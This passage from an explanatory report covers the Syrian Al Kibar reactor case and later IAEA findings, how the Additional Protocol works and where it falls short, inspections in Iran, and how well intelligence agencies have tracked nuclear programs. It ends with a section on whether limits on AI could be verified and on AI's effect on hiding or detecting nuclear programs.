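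In the spring of 2007 the United States acquired dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building during construction. They showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel and a pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods like the one at Yongbyon. To check that the photographs showed this building and not a reactor elsewhere, analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to those in satellite images. They also followed a duct from a crawlspace beside the reactor to the window where it came out, and found the same duct in a satellite image.

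The officials would not say who had taken the photographs or which country had obtained them, but the pictures still made an impression on outside experts. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) responded to the news of them with "Well, finally, some evidence." "BoE" stands for "Box on the Euphrates", the blog's nickname for the site.

Israel bombed the building on September 6, 2007, about six years after construction began. The American officials said Syria had not yet loaded any fuel but could have started the reactor within weeks or months. They had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force, but Israel acted without asking for their approval.

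### What the Americans were sure of

The officials gave reporters a separate level of confidence for each of their conclusions:

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterward |
| The reactor was for a weapons program | Low |

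The last line puzzled the reporters. The officials said they did believe the reactor was for weapons, because it could not produce electricity and was poorly suited to research. "Low" meant that this belief rested on reasoning, with little direct evidence. They had found no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar, without which Syria could not have extracted any plutonium, and they could not say where the fuel would come from. One official said they had learned from earlier experience, presumably with Iraq, to separate evidence from assessment in this way.

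A reporter also questioned the North Korean link. The officials had used a video to argue that only North Korea had built such a reactor in the previous 35 years. But Yongbyon is based on Calder Hall, an old British reactor whose design had long been public, so Syria might have copied it without help. One official answered that they had a decade of evidence of cooperation, and that what they had detected since the strike strengthened their belief that North Koreans had worked on this reactor.

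### Syria's denials and the IAEA's verdict

President Bashar al-Assad said that Israel had hit "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Syria blew up the remains in October 2007, removed equipment and buried the rest, so there was little left to inspect by the time the IAEA received the American information in 2008. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA regretted that nobody had told it in time and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

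Inspectors visited the site only once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this unlikely, given the shape and location of the particles. The steel and graphite were weaker evidence, because the steel suited a reactor but also had other uses, and the graphite particles were too small for a purity test.

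Satellite images were more useful after the bombing than before it, because analysts could now use them to test Syria's account of the site. Syria said that the river pumps there supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometers away. Images from before the bombing showed no connection to that plant, but they did show pipes that could carry river water to the building and back. The pumps had enough capacity to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. After the bombing, Syria removed part of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the treatment plant. Its demolition work also uncovered thick concrete structures where a reactor of this type would have them.

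Purchasing records also raised suspicion. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration, and the commission stopped deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear purpose.

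Overhead images showed the building's size, location and rough construction history, and gave good grounds for rejecting Syria's explanation of the pumps. They were not enough to identify the finished, disguised building as a reactor while it was standing. They also helped little with three other Syrian sites that governments had linked to the project. Syria kept inspectors out of those sites, and in 2011 the IAEA could not say what they were for. It did conclude that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board found Syria in non-compliance.

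### What inspectors found after 2024

In 2024 inspectors finally sampled the three related sites. They found processed natural uranium at one of them, some of it consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples in Syria* (2025). Assad fell at the end of 2024, and the new government gave the IAEA wide access. On July 17, 2026, the government told the IAEA about another undeclared site.

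Inspectors went there in August and had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material inside, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), and the IAEA established that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria probably had enough fuel to start Al Kibar.

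Israel seems to have known about the store before the IAEA did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel had closely monitored a facility called "Site 99" over the previous two years, and that two Israeli officials said Assad's government had kept material from the reactor project there.

The discovery answered the question about fuel that American officials could not answer in 2008. The IAEA also filled the other gap in their evidence when it reported that one of the three related sites had been for storing construction materials and for "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). If Syria planned to extract plutonium, the case that the reactor was for weapons is much stronger than it was in 2008, when confidence in it was "low". The National Research Council estimates that 250 megawatts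 yields ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year, so a 25-megawatt reactor would have yielded about one bomb's worth.

Excavation at Al Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. News reports differ on how firmly the IAEA now concludes that the building was a reactor. Murphy wrote that the agency had confirmed it, but a later Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*, reported that the agency still used the words "very likely". The difference matters little, because the agency lists the reactor among the facilities that Syria should have declared.

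Grossi called the reactor "a very serious proliferation concern" but said that intentions "cannot be judged". Nobody has asked the IAEA to look further into North Korea's part in the project, according to AFP's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). On September 9, 2026, the agency's board declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, 25 years after work on the reactor probably began.

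## The Additional Protocol and the overall record of detection

Inspectors could tear down walls in Syria in 2026 because a new government let them. They usually have only the access a state has agreed to in writing, and until the late 1990s those agreements gave them almost no way to look for hidden sites. Governments created the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement, to change this.

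### From Iraq to the 1997 model

The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden enrichment work beside inspected buildings pushed governments toward reform. In 1993 the IAEA's staff began a plan that they meant to finish in two years and so called "Programme 93+2". According to Baker, the IAEA concluded that its existing agreements already allowed part of the plan, which was to take environmental samples and to ask for a new plant's design much earlier, and it began using these powers. Iran later disputed the rule on earlier designs in the case of Fordow.

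The remaining measures needed each state's consent. A committee of member states negotiated the terms in 1996 and 1997. Early drafts would have let inspectors take samples almost anywhere in a country, for any purpose. Governments objected that this was too intrusive and might conflict with their constitutions. They also pointed out that their own officials might have no right to enter a building with no nuclear material in it, let alone at an hour's notice. The committee narrowed the text, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted it as the Model Additional Protocol, also known as INFCIRC/540.

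### What a state agrees to

*States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a memo for the US Congress, lists the main obligations. The table compares them with what inspectors can do under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone.

| Place or activity | Safeguards agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
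| Uranium mines and mills | No regular inspection | State reports location and capacity; inspectors can visit |
| Workshops making centrifuge parts | No duty to report | State reports them; inspectors can visit |
| Nuclear fuel research without nuclear material | No duty to report | State reports it; inspectors can visit |
| Other buildings on an inspected site | No routine access | State describes each one; inspectors can visit at two hours' notice during an inspection |
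| Anywhere else | Special inspection only | Inspectors can ask to take samples at 24 hours' notice |

The IAEA calls these extra visits "complementary access". States must also report trade in certain nuclear equipment and their nuclear plans for the next ten years.

A state can lie in these reports, but a more detailed lie is easier to catch. Before the protocol, a state could legally make centrifuge parts without telling anybody, as long as it kept uranium out of the machines. Under a protocol, an unreported workshop is itself a violation, and the state will struggle to give an innocent reason for leaving it out. Honest reports can help too. If a waste store contains less plutonium than it should, the missing plutonium may have gone to a hidden plant.

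### What inspectors still cannot do

The protocol does not give inspectors a general right to search a country. They must name the place they want to visit, and they need a reason to go, because the protocol forbids them to check a state's extra reports "mechanistically or systematically". At a location the state has not reported, they may take environmental samples, but they may look around or use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that cannot let them in must make "every reasonable effort" to meet their requirements at a nearby location or by other means.

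The state can also insist on "managed access". For instance, it may cover equipment or keep inspectors out of certain rooms to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit. Military sites are not exempt from visits. If a state refuses a visit, the IAEA's director general can call for a special inspection, which North Korea rejected in 1993.

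Inspectors use complementary access sparingly. Roberts (2012) reports in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* that they made 142 such visits in 2010, compared with 1,750 inspections.

The protocol is also voluntary. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. India and the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have protocols that differ significantly from the model, according to NTI (2021), a Washington nonproliferation group. Adoption can be slow. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that the agency's board approved Algeria's protocol in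 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

States that adopt an Additional Protocol can get lighter inspections in return. Once the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, inspectors visit its declared sites less often and accept a lower chance of detecting a loss of nuclear material. The reasoning is that diverted fuel is much less useful to a state with no secret plant to process it. But this makes a wrong conclusion dangerous, because the state would then have a secret plant and weaker checks on its declared material.

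The IAEA seems cautious about concluding that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the proportion was similar before the pandemic. It never draws this conclusion for a state without a protocol.

### Iran since 2016

Iran signed an Additional Protocol but never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016, as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's orders. By then Iran had faced almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

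During those five years the IAEA asked for complementary access to three suspected sites in Iran and took samples there. It found particles of man-made uranium at all three, and Iran struggled to explain them. Other governments had told the agency about at least some of the sites. Iran claimed that there had been no activity at one location during a certain period, but commercial satellite images contradicted this.

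This is probably the protocol's best result so far. Without the protocol, the IAEA would have needed a special inspection to sample places Iran had never declared. But the particles did not show what Iran had been doing, and Baker could not tell how long the IAEA had taken to discover it. The episode is good evidence that inspectors with a protocol can confirm a tip, but much weaker evidence that they would do so in time.

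Iran revealed its next undisclosed plant itself when it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant the next day, but the 12-day Israeli and American bombing campaign began that day and the inspection never took place. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites since.

In June 2026 Grossi, the IAEA's director general, signaled that inspectors would visit Iran's enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). But Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In November Grossi told the agency's board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr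 power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

That month the IAEA also told its members that it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex targeted in the bombing, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In March Grossi had said that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in those tunnels. If both beliefs are right, Iran has an enrichment plant and near-weapon-grade uranium in the same tunnel complex, which no inspector has entered since the bombing.

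The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued in 2026 that the United States should accept no new deal unless Iran is legally bound to apply the protocol in full. That makes sense as a way to look for further secret sites, but it would not have solved the problem at Isfahan. Iran has declared that plant, and its ordinary safeguards agreement already obliges it to let inspectors in. Since Iran is refusing access it has already promised, another promise would help only if other governments were more willing to enforce it. The Stimson Center also asks for a "credible enforcement framework", which is probably harder to get.

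### Who finds the hidden sites

Baker reviewed published histories of the seven states known to have pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four of them. It began investigating in Iran, North Korea and Syria mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers the Security Council had given it after the war. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's own routine work led it to a hidden site.

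In a paper for a 2012 conference on nonproliferation policy, Roberts wrote that in the four most prominent cases, the IAEA appeared to meet its formal goals for timely detection while the state continued its illegal work. This could happen because the goals cover material the inspectors already know about. Roberts credited the IAEA with detecting the violation in only one case, North Korea.

Baker and Roberts seem to disagree about North Korea because Roberts was counting the false declaration, which inspectors caught themselves, while Baker was counting the suspected waste sites, which American images revealed. Four cases are too few for a reliable percentage. Still, experts seem to agree that the IAEA cannot replace the information intelligence agencies give it, and Baker found nobody who argued the opposite.

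Almost none of these states had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, so their history barely tests it. Baker compared a list of when states pursued weapons with the IAEA's list of protocols and found only one overlap, Iran. The protocol did help the IAEA uncover past laboratory experiments in South Korea and Egypt, but these were small and not part of a weapons program. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making or processing nuclear material while under a protocol, and therefore calls the protocol nearly untested.

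Deterrence may explain some of that clean record, but most of the states that accepted a protocol probably had no plans to cheat, so one would expect a nearly clean record even if the protocol deterred nobody. Baker was writing in 2023, before Iran declared the Isfahan plant. If Iran started building it before February 2021, while it was still applying the protocol, the record is not clean. The IAEA has seen neither the plant nor its design, so it is poorly placed to determine when construction began.

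### How accurate intelligence has been

When inspectors depend on tips from intelligence agencies, the accuracy of those agencies matters. Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, spent several years searching government archives and requesting the release of secret documents to compare how accurately American, British, West German and East German agencies tracked foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War. He summarized the results for Good Authority, a political science website. American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while West and East German estimates were wrong half the time. From the 1960s on, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

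Some of his other findings bear directly on inspections:

- Stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence estimates, even where inspectors were only checking declared sites. Bollfrass thinks their presence makes secret work much harder to hide.
- Estimates were less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports. This surprised him, since one would expect foreign purchases to be easier to track. British and American agencies watched Khan buying parts for Pakistan and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.
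- Analysts learned a lot from the commitments a government refused to make, because a refusal hinted at which options it wanted to keep.

The last finding makes the protocol's voluntary status slightly less of a weakness, because a state that rejects the protocol draws attention to itself.

The 90% figure can overstate how well analysts detect secret programs. An estimate that missed a program nobody ever discovered would count as correct. The figure also depends on how many easy cases it includes. If analysts assessed 100 countries, five of which had secret programs, and reported that none did, they would be right 95% of the time but would have missed all five programs.

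Baker gives some reasons to think that few programs have stayed secret for good. A government that builds a bomb to deter its enemies or gain prestige usually wants others to know about it, and new governments sometimes reveal what old ones hid. These are decent reasons to doubt that there are many unknown nuclear powers. They apply less to programs that a state abandoned halfway, and a new government may take a long time to arrive. Syria's store of uranium metal came to light almost 19 years after Israel bombed the reactor.

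Besides a correct estimate, inspectors need to know which building to visit. American analysts rightly suspected nuclear work in Syria two years before they knew which region to search. Bollfrass would presumably count that estimate as a success, but inspectors could not have acted on it.

### The false alarm over Iraq

Bollfrass describes the overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs in 2003 as a major exception to the usual pattern. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Part of their evidence was that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes, which were actually for artillery rockets. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq the following month, and in March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived program. The United States and its allies invaded less than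 two weeks later. American investigators searched the country after the war and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

The earlier failure may have contributed to this one. The same agencies had missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites before 1991, so their analysts had good reason to fear missing something again. Iraq had also spent years deceiving inspectors, which made even its true denials hard to believe.

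If Bollfrass's error rate and his ten-to-one ratio held for the same estimates, fewer than one in 100 would be an overestimate. But the overestimate about Iraq helped start a war, so counting errors without weighing their consequences is misleading. The episode is also the best argument for letting inspectors check what intelligence agencies tell them. The inspectors were right in 2003, though this did not change the decision to invade. Baker suggests that the IAEA's findings carry international credibility that a national agency, with its secret methods and its own government's interests, cannot easily get.

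### AI agreements and new technology

Some researchers have used this record to judge whether governments could verify a treaty limiting artificial intelligence. Baker expresses "qualified optimism" about verifying rules for training very large AI models, which takes thousands of specialized chips. He thinks the main difficulties would be no worse than those governments managed with nuclear weapons, if they first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and start with a limited system they can strengthen later. But he notes that AI has no obvious counterpart to the telltale particles that enrichment leaves behind. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, judges that the research behind better models "appears more difficult to detect" than the secret weapons programs of the past. Its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centers, and researchers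 can do a lot with few chips. Scher cites an analysis that found that about half the technical advances behind two well-known AI models had needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. The two views are compatible, because large training runs are much more visible than small experiments.

New technology may also change how easily a state can hide nuclear work. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this as a race. They subtract the international community's ability to detect a program, *D*, from a state's ability to hide one, *P*:

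*P* − *D* = 20 − 50 = −30

The negative result means that detection has the advantage today. Allison and Herzog chose the numbers to reflect what most experts believe rather than measuring them, and they use the model to explore what might happen, not to predict it. They assume that commercial demand will keep improving tools that also help a state hide a nuclear program, such as AI systems that can stand in for scarce experts. They say detection has improved mainly in jumps after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's program led to the Additional Protocol. If that pattern continues, detection's advantage could shrink or reverse.

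Allison and Herzog's most worrying example is 3D printing of centrifuge parts. A state that could print its own rotors would rely less on foreign suppliers, and a supplier's shipment exposed Libya's program. But states may take longer to adopt this technology than the model suggests. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery's argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programs, though they expect AI to spread more easily than earlier tools. AI can also help agencies search satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret program.
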